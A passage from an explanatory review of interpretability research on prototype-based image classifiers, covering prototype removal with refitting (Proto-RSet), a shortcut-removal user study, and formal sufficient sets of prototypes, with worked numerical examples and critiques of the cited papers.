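With refitting, *d*ⱼ is still −*w*ⱼ, but the other weights can move to wherever the loss is lowest. At that point, the slope of the loss is zero for every weight except *w*ⱼ. The slope is **Hd**, so **Hd** has a single non-zero entry, in position *j*, which we can call μ. Multiplying by the inverse of **H** shows that **d** is μ times the *j*-th column of **H**⁻¹. Its *j*-th entry must equal −*w*ⱼ, so μ = −*w*ⱼ / (**H**⁻¹)ⱼⱼ. Because **Hd** has only one non-zero entry, **d**ᵀ**Hd** reduces to *d*ⱼμ, which gives

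cost with refitting = *w*ⱼ² / ( 2 (**H**⁻¹)ⱼⱼ )

Each remaining weight *w*ᵢ changes by −*w*ⱼ (**H**⁻¹)ᵢⱼ / (**H**⁻¹)ⱼⱼ.

For example, suppose a model has two prototypes with a weight of 1 each, and

**H** = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Plain removal of either prototype costs 0.5. The diagonal entries of **H**⁻¹ are 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so removal with refitting costs 1 / (2 × 5.26) = 0.095 and raises the other weight to 1.9. The saving depends on the off-diagonal entry:

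| Off-diagonal entry of **H** | Cost of plain removal | Cost with refitting | Other weight after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 1.99 |

If the lowest loss in the 0.9 example is 1, Proto-RSet accepts any last layer with a loss up to 1.1. After one prototype is removed, refitting brings the loss to 1.095, so the plane just cuts the ellipsoid. Without refitting, the loss would be 1.5. The model can do without either prototype but not both, because removing both would raise the loss by 1.9, to 2.9, and leave no weights for refitting to adjust.

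### Why different-looking prototypes can replace each other

The off-diagonal entries of **H** depend on activations rather than on what the prototypes look like. For two prototypes of the same class, the entry is an average over the training images of

*a*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ · *p* (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the class. The entry is therefore large when both prototypes are active on images where the model is undecided about the class.

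The two activations don't even have to rise and fall together. Suppose that both average 0.8 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every image. The average product of the two activations is 0.64 and the average square of each is 0.65, so the off-diagonal entry is 98 per cent of the diagonal one. Refitting then avoids about 97 per cent of the increase in loss from removal. This is because each prototype mostly contributes a steady amount of support for its class, which any other prototype of the class can supply.

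This may explain why, in Donnelly and colleagues' bird model, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled after they removed the different-looking prototype 414. In another example, removing a prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, raised the weight of another prototype of that species from 5.014 to 9.029, an increase of 80 per cent. This is close to the 90 per cent in the two-prototype example, though the real model also adjusted other weights. The adjustment happens only because an optimiser changes the weights after the removal, unlike the compensation by later layers in a language model.

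Both formulas for the increase in loss depend on the bowl approximation, which can be badly wrong for large changes. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 5 logits on a training image. A removal that cuts that lead by 6 logits would flip the answer. The bowl approximation, which expands the loss around the original weights, predicts that the loss on that image rises by only 0.16, but it actually rises by 1.31. The approximation fails because the model was very confident before the removal, and the loss is nearly flat there. Donnelly and colleagues describe Proto-RSet as guaranteeing performance, but the guarantee covers an estimate of the training loss. Only experiments can show whether accuracy on new images holds up.

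### Random removals and a contradictory caption

In tests on 18 models, covering three datasets and six feature extractors, Proto-RSet removed up to 100 random prototypes from each model. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly in every case. Setup took less than 20 minutes per trained model, and each removal then took at most a few seconds.

Two of the alternatives Donnelly and colleagues tried also adjust the last layer. One permanently deletes the unwanted prototypes and re-optimises all the other weights. The other sets the unwanted weights to zero and then re-optimises the whole last layer with a penalty on those weights, so they can grow back. Donnelly and colleagues name permanent deletion in the text of the paper as the only alternative that didn't lose accuracy, but name the version with the penalty in the caption of the corresponding graph.

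The text is more likely to be right, because permanent deletion with refitting directly solves the problem that Proto-RSet solves approximately, so the two should give similar results. The disagreement matters little for comparing removal with and without refitting, because either way, plain removal lost accuracy and at least one form of refitting did not.

The version with the penalty also allowed the weights of supposedly removed prototypes to grow back, and these weights became larger the more prototypes Donnelly and colleagues tried to remove. An experimenter who refits this way could report that a model does well without a prototype it is still using, so it is worth checking the prototype's weight again after refitting.

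### Thirty-one people remove coloured squares

Donnelly and colleagues then asked people to correct a model with a known shortcut. They added a coloured square to every training photograph for 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on the altered dataset. The validation and test photographs had no squares. Crowd workers looked through the model's 1,509 prototypes and removed those that focused entirely on a square.

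The study includes 31 workers. The researchers rejected submissions from another 20 because those workers had found too few of the square prototypes or had removed more than two prototypes taken from photographs without a square. The 31 workers removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each. Donnelly and colleagues had identified only 27 as clearly showing nothing but squares, so at least about two thirds of the average worker's removals were less clear-cut.

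They applied each worker's choices with four methods and measured the change in accuracy on the validation photographs. The figures are means and standard deviations across the workers:

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −6.4 ± 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Refitting with a penalty | −0.6 ± 0.6 | 8.4 ± 0.2 |
| Proto-RSet | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 2.1 ± 1.3 |
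| ProtoPDebug | +0.8 ± 10.4 | 93.7 ± 52.4 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to what any one user could expect. The standard deviation was 10.4 points, so some corrections must have made the model much worse and others much better. Proto-RSet and refitting with a penalty both kept accuracy close to its original level for nearly every user.

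The 6.4-point fall in accuracy after removal without refitting doesn't measure how much the model used the squares, because the validation photographs had none. Some of the removed prototypes probably matched parts of birds as well. Even a prototype that matches only squares probably activates a little on photographs without them, which gives its class some support on every image. Removing it puts that class at a disadvantage against classes that lost no prototypes. Refitting can correct this by raising the weights of the class's other prototypes, which may be why it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

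Removing a prototype without refitting can change the model's answers in two ways, by taking away evidence about the image and by upsetting the balance between classes. An experimenter who wants to measure only the first effect could replace the prototype's activation with its average instead of zero.

These figures don't show whether the corrected models stopped using the squares. To find out, Donnelly and colleagues would have needed test photographs with squares of the wrong colour, like the malignant lesions with pasted patches that Nauta and colleagues used. The corrected models may still use the squares, because refitting minimises the loss on training photographs that still contain them. If some of the remaining prototypes respond to squares, giving them more weight can lower that loss. Donnelly and colleagues recognised part of this problem and allowed the training loss to rise by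 20 per cent instead of 10, because a low loss on these photographs is a less reliable sign of a good model.

They also counted the square prototypes that remained after applying one worker's choices. The Proto-RSet model still had seven (0.5 per cent of its prototypes), and the ProtoPDebug model had 21 (6.3 per cent). Proto-RSet's seven remained because the worker hadn't selected them, whereas ProtoPDebug can't guarantee that it will remove a prototype the user rejects.

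Refitting on images without the shortcut should keep the model from relying on it again. Nauta and colleagues suggest something similar for PIP-Net, citing earlier evidence that retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on a small set of such images can stop the network from using a shortcut.

### A prototype that the model couldn't lose

A second skin-lesion model gives the clearest example of what refitting measures. Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to sort photographs into seven categories. They judged that ten of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of the ten, which left 12 prototypes and raised test accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. It could not remove the tenth without pushing the loss past the limit.

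When they removed it anyway and repeated the other nine removals with refitting, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. They had wanted to remove this tenth prototype because it seemed to be a shortcut. The large fall in accuracy shows that the other prototypes couldn't replace it, but not that it was medically sound. Each prototype supports only one category, so this one may have been among the few left for its category.

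Donnelly and colleagues then added 25 new prototypes, taken from random patches of the training photographs. They removed nine of these because they mostly showed background, along with all ten of the original targets. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same test accuracy as the original, 70.4 per cent. The tenth prototype, which had been indispensable among the original 21, was no longer needed in the larger set. How much a task needs a prototype therefore depends on which other prototypes are available.

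### Use and need

Removing prototypes without refitting measures how much the trained model relies on them, while refitting the other weights after removal measures how much the task requires them, given the prototypes that remain. Training loss can't rise more with refitting than without it, because refitting could always leave the other weights unchanged. Test accuracy can fall more with refitting, however, since refitting may fit the training images better and new images worse.

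Before prototype 414 was removed, the bird model computed its answers partly from it, so an explanation that left it out would have misdescribed those answers. The smaller effect of removal is therefore not a truer measure of the prototype's importance than the larger one. The higher weight on prototype 415 belongs to a different model, so an explanation of the original can't use the new weights, even if both models give the same answers.

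A small drop in performance after refitting is also weak evidence about faithfulness, because removing almost any duplicated or easily replaced prototype will produce one. Measuring the drop after refitting is useful for practical questions, such as whether a user can delete a prototype that looks like a shortcut without ruining the model. Removal without refitting would overestimate the damage in that case.

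The answer also depends on how much of the model the researcher allows to change. Adjusting the last layer gives one estimate of how much the task needs the removed prototypes, adding new prototypes gives a lower one, and retraining the feature extractor might lower it further. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that Proto-RSet covers only part of the Rashomon set, because it fixes the extractor and the prototypes. When Proto-RSet cannot remove a prototype, another network might still do the task equally well without anything like it.

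Later work on Rashomon sets supports this caution. *Many Ways to be Right* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how neural networks can perform identically while relying on different features. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Deng and Barnard) warns that explaining a single model can mislead when many near-optimal models would give different explanations. This is a problem for someone who wants to use the model to learn which features matter for diagnosing skin cancer. It matters less to a doctor who wants to know why the hospital's model classified a particular lesion as benign, because the other models did not produce that classification.

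## Finding sets of prototypes that are enough to fix a prediction

A removal test takes a prototype away and checks whether the answer changes. The converse question is which set of activations guarantees the answer, whatever values the others take. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, call such a set an abductive latent explanation. In research on formal logic, an abductive explanation is a set of input features, usually pixels for images, that guarantees a classifier's answer. A latent one uses values inside the network instead. Soria and colleagues chose prototypes because they expect people to understand them more easily than pixels.

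### Any two of the three prototypes

In the earlier three-prototype example, prototypes 1 and 2 support class A with activations of 0.9 and 0.8, prototype 3 supports class B with 0.7, and each weight is 2. Suppose a user knows only some of these activations, and the others could be anything from 0 to 1. The known ones guarantee A if it wins even in the worst case, with every unknown activation for A at 0 and every unknown activation for B at 1:

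| Known activations | Lowest logit of A | Highest logit of B | Is A guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | No |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | No |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.4 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Yes |

Knowing any two of the three activations guarantees A, but knowing only one does not. Prototype 3 is in two of the three sufficient pairs even though it is evidence against A, because knowing its activation rules out stronger evidence for B. An explanation that lists only the prototypes supporting the winning class would omit prototype 3.

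In the removal test on this model, A still won without prototype 1, and also without prototype 2. So neither is necessary for the answer, and neither is sufficient. Whether prototype 1 is necessary depends on the actual activations of the other prototypes, which the removal leaves in place. Whether it is sufficient depends on the values they could have had. Small changes to the example produce other combinations:

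| Version of the example | Does A win without prototype 1, and without prototype 2? | Does either prototype alone guarantee A? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No |
| Activation 3 is 0.95 | No | No |
| Prototypes 1 and 2 have weights of 3 | Yes | Yes |

If the evidence for B is stronger, both of A's prototypes are necessary. Larger weights make either one sufficient, so removing one doesn't change the prediction. A prototype can also be both necessary and sufficient. If prototype 1 had a weight of 4 and prototype 2 a weight of 0, knowing activation 1 would guarantee A, and removing prototype 1 would make B win.

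If a group of prototypes guarantees the answer, the answer stays the same whatever allowed values the other activations take. So if removing some prototypes changes the answer, the ones left in place are not sufficient. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that they are sufficient, because the experimenter has tried only one combination of values. For example, prototype 1 would seem sufficient if the experimenter kept it and removed the rest, as the proto-lm experiments did with groups, but it doesn't guarantee A, because activation 3 could have been 1.

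### How a ranked list can guarantee an answer

Soria and colleagues define an explanation of an image as a set of conditions on the network's internal values. The image itself meets the conditions, and the explanation is correct if

every image whose internal values meet the conditions gets the same class.

They show how an ordinary prototype explanation can fail this requirement with an invented classifier for two species of penguin:

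| Prototype | Activation | Weight to emperor penguin | Weight to royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. If an explanation shows only the most active prototype, it attributes the prediction to the royal beak. But another image could have the same royal-beak activation of 8, with the emperor beak at 6 and the neck patch at 7. The emperor logit would then be 137, and the model would predict emperor even though the explanation still applied.

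Adding the second most active prototype, the neck patch, is enough to guarantee the prediction. The list is ranked by activation, so no unlisted prototype can be more active than the last one listed. The neck patch has an activation of 3, so the remaining three prototypes can't exceed 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and black back are at 3 and the royal crest is at 0, and royal still wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, so it helps guarantee the prediction only by limiting how active the remaining prototypes can be.

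### Three ways to compute the sets

The first method, top-*k*, generalises this procedure. It adds prototypes in order of activation and checks the worst case against each competing class after every addition. To construct the worst case for a competitor, it sets each unlisted prototype's activation to the ceiling if the prototype's weight favours that competitor, and to zero if it favours the predicted class. The method stops when the predicted class scores higher than every competitor in these worst cases. Because it ignores weights when choosing the next prototype, the list can include prototypes that contribute nothing to either class and only lower the ceiling. A prototype's presence in the set is therefore not evidence that the model relied on it.

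The other two methods use the distances between a ProtoPNet's prototypes, which are known because the prototypes have fixed positions. Their sets consist of pairs, each giving the distance between one cell of the image's grid and one prototype. Suppose a cell is at distance 1 from prototype 1, and prototypes 1 and 2 are 4 apart. By the triangle inequality, the cell must be between 3 and 5 from prototype 2. ProtoPNet's formula then puts its similarity to prototype 2 between 0.04 and 0.11, so the user knows that the cell hardly matches prototype 2 even if the explanation leaves out that pair.

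The third method combines a cell's distances to several prototypes. A cell at distance 5 from one prototype lies on a sphere of radius 5 around it. If the cell is also at distance 5 from a second prototype, and the two prototypes are 6 apart, the cell must lie where the two spheres meet. Every point there is on a smaller sphere, of radius 4, around the midpoint between the prototypes. If a third prototype is 10 from that midpoint, its distance to the cell must be between 6 and 14. Each additional prototype shrinks the smaller sphere or leaves it the same size.

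The sphere method can still be less precise than the triangle inequality. If the third prototype were a duplicate of the first, the triangle inequality would show that the cell is exactly 5 away from it, but the sphere method would allow any distance up to 7. Soria and colleagues also give a formula for the new sphere's centre that always moves it from the first prototype towards the second. If the cell lies on the side of the first prototype facing away from the second, the centre should move the other way, so code that followed the formula could give false guarantees.

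After either geometric method has found enough pairs, a second pass tries deleting each pair and keeps it only if the guarantee fails without it. The final set has no unnecessary pairs, but a different starting set might have led to a smaller one.

### How many activations it takes

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, with ten prototypes per class and a VGG, ResNet or WideResNet extractor. The table gives the average size of the sets:

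| Dataset | Prototypes in the model | Top-*k* prototypes, right answers | Top-*k* prototypes, wrong answers | Triangle-inequality pairs, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 |
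| CUB (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 |

Prototype models commonly show users the ten most active prototypes. On every dataset except MNIST, guaranteeing the prediction took more than ten on average, and for correctly classified birds it took 217. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading. The averages don't establish that, because a few images with very large sets can raise an average sharply. Correctly classified cars averaged 12.3, so ten prototypes may well have been enough for many of them. It would have been better to report the share of images for which ten are enough. A list of ten is also misleading only if the user takes it as a guarantee.

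Wrong answers needed larger sets, and for birds and pets the triangle inequality needed every possible pair (98,000 for birds). Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of the set could indicate the model's uncertainty. This seems plausible, but wrong answers usually have narrow margins, which make a guarantee harder to reach. The margin itself may be just as good an indicator and is much easier to compute.

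To compare the methods, they multiply the top-*k* sizes by the number of cells, since one activation limits the similarity of every cell. By this count, the sets for correctly classified birds contain 10,632 items with top-*k* and 671 with the triangle inequality. But a user would have to read 217 lines for top-*k* and 671 for the triangle inequality. CIFAR-10 allows a fairer comparison because its grid has only one cell, so each pair corresponds to a single prototype. There, the triangle inequality reduced the average set from 36.9 prototypes to 6.6.

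Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the methods to prototype models that don't use ordinary distance. On birds, the top-*k* method gave these results, as means and standard deviations:

| Model | Prototypes needed | Share of the model's prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 ± 218 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 ± 211 | 4.7 |
| ProtoPool | 67 ± 44 | 30.5 |
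| TesNet | 58 ± 156 | 2.9 |
| PIP-Net | 18 ± 38 | 2.3 |

For three of the models, the standard deviation is about twice the mean or more, so most photographs must need far fewer prototypes than the average, while a few need hundreds. For PIP-Net on birds, ten prototypes are probably often enough to guarantee the prediction.

PIP-Net's design allows another method because its weights are never negative and most are zero. A user who knows the few activations that support the predicted class therefore knows that class's exact logit. Only the competitors' logits remain uncertain, as when the user knew activations 1 and 2 in the three-prototype example. The method starts with the prototypes that support the predicted class, then adds whichever one most reduces the strongest competitor's highest possible logit. On pets, it needed 30 prototypes, compared with 131 for top-*k*. On birds, it needed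 28.1 per cent of all prototypes, far more than top-*k*.

*Beyond L₂* describes PIP-Net's sets as the smallest on every dataset. This doesn't seem right for pets, where TesNet needed 4.4 per cent of its prototypes, or about 16 if it had ten per class. The paper also recommends comparing models by the share of possible items in the set. By that measure, the best method is one that uses PIP-Net's softmax, which makes the values in each cell add up to 1, so a prototype with 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for all the others. The resulting sets are 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the possible pairs, but on flowers that is still 250 pairs, far too many for a user to read.

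Set sizes also vary a lot between networks of the same design. On flowers, the sets calculated with the triangle inequality averaged 547 pairs for the ProtoPNet in the first paper and 5,273 for the one in the second. A set size therefore describes a particular trained network and method of calculation, and attributing it to the design is risky.

### Keeping only the most active prototypes

Users may not need a guarantee if the prototypes they see are usually enough in practice. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, tested this on the CUB bird photographs with models built on ResNet-18. For each photograph, they kept only the most active prototypes, from 1 to 100 of them, and checked whether the reduced model gave the same answer as the full one, whether or not that answer was right.

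With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet and a variant called Deformable ProtoPNet gave the same answer as the full model for most photographs. ProtoPool, which shares 202 prototypes among the 200 species, did so for only 12 per cent of photographs with ten prototypes and 39 per cent with 100.

ProtoPNet's result is consistent with its needing hundreds of prototypes to guarantee a prediction. The reduced model uses only one set of replacement values for the removed prototypes' activations, presumably zeros, but a guarantee has to hold even when all of a competing class's prototypes are as active as the ceiling allows.

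ProtoPool's results are harder to reconcile. In *Beyond L₂*, it needed its 67 most active prototypes on average to guarantee a prediction. The standard deviation was 44, so 100 prototypes should be enough for most photographs. Removing the rest then can't change the prediction, provided that the replacement values are in the allowed range, so agreement should have been well above 39 per cent. The two studies trained separate networks, which may explain the difference. The replacement value may also matter. Davoodi and colleagues don't give one, and zero may mean something different in ProtoPool than in ProtoPNet, because ProtoPool subtracts each prototype's average similarity over the image from its maximum.

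They then tested whether people could use the reduced explanations. They selected images for which ten prototypes were enough, showed crowd workers those ten with their relative activations and class numbers, and asked which class the model had chosen. Workers were right for 96.0 per cent of ProtoPNet's explanations and 48.8 per cent of ProtoPool's. As in the proto-lm study, workers could do well by following the labels. This was harder with ProtoPool because each prototype came with three class numbers instead of one. The test also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough, which were the great majority of bird images for ProtoPool.

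### Seven prototypes for seven classes

A model with very few prototypes is easy to explain completely. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on seven groups of animals from ImageNet, including foxes, wolves and domestic cats, with one prototype for each group. The model reached about 88 per cent accuracy, and a user could calculate every prediction exactly from the seven activations and the weights. But the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the image regions they matched.

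This is possible because the model only has to tell the classes apart. Suppose the best match for the fox prototype is at distance 5 and the best match for every other prototype is at distance 6. With equal weights, the model predicts "fox", even though nothing in the photograph is close to the fox prototype. The seven activations are enough to fix the prediction, but the explanation "this looks like that" is false. Training on class labels doesn't penalise this mismatch, which is another reason a model's similarity can differ from a person's.

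Davoodi and colleagues don't give a resemblance score for the seven-prototype model, so the size of the effect is unclear. They argue that having more prototypes makes a close match more likely, until duplicates reduce the benefit. If they are right, using fewer prototypes to shorten complete explanations may also mean that each match tells the user less about the image.

### Activations that no photograph produces

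Even a set of prototypes that guarantees the prediction doesn't show which pixels produced its activations, so leakage can still mislead the user. The user also can't tell by looking whether the guarantee holds for another photograph with a similar head, because it requires the same activations.

Exact values are often stricter than necessary. In the three-prototype example, a user who knows that activation 3 is 0.7 needs to know only that activation 1 is above 0.7, not that it is 0.9. An explanation that gave such thresholds would cover more images, although the user would still need the network to measure the activations.

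The calculation may also allow combinations of activations that no real image produces. The top-*k* method lets each unlisted activation vary independently, so the calculation includes cases where one of two duplicate prototypes is highly active and the other is at zero. In ProtoPNet, an activation can't be zero at all. The guarantee still holds when such cases are included, but the sets are larger than they need to be. If activation 2 in the example were always 0.8 when activation 1 is 0.9, knowing activation 1 alone would be enough, because A's logit would be 3.4 and B's could not exceed 2.

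Soria and colleagues see the large sets as a finding about prototype networks, not a limitation of their method. Their results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the method is partly responsible, since explaining the same network's correct answers took less than a fifth as many prototypes with the triangle inequality as with top-*k*. They also acknowledge that they sometimes widened the bounds to allow for errors in how software libraries compute distances, which may have affected the sizes of the sets.

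A less strict test would replace the unlisted activations with values from other photographs and count how often the answer stays the same. Taking all the replacement values in each trial from a single photograph would preserve the correlations among them, though they could still be unrealistic in combination with the listed activations. The test wouldn't guarantee that ten prototypes are always enough, but it would show how often they are when the others take values that occur in practice.
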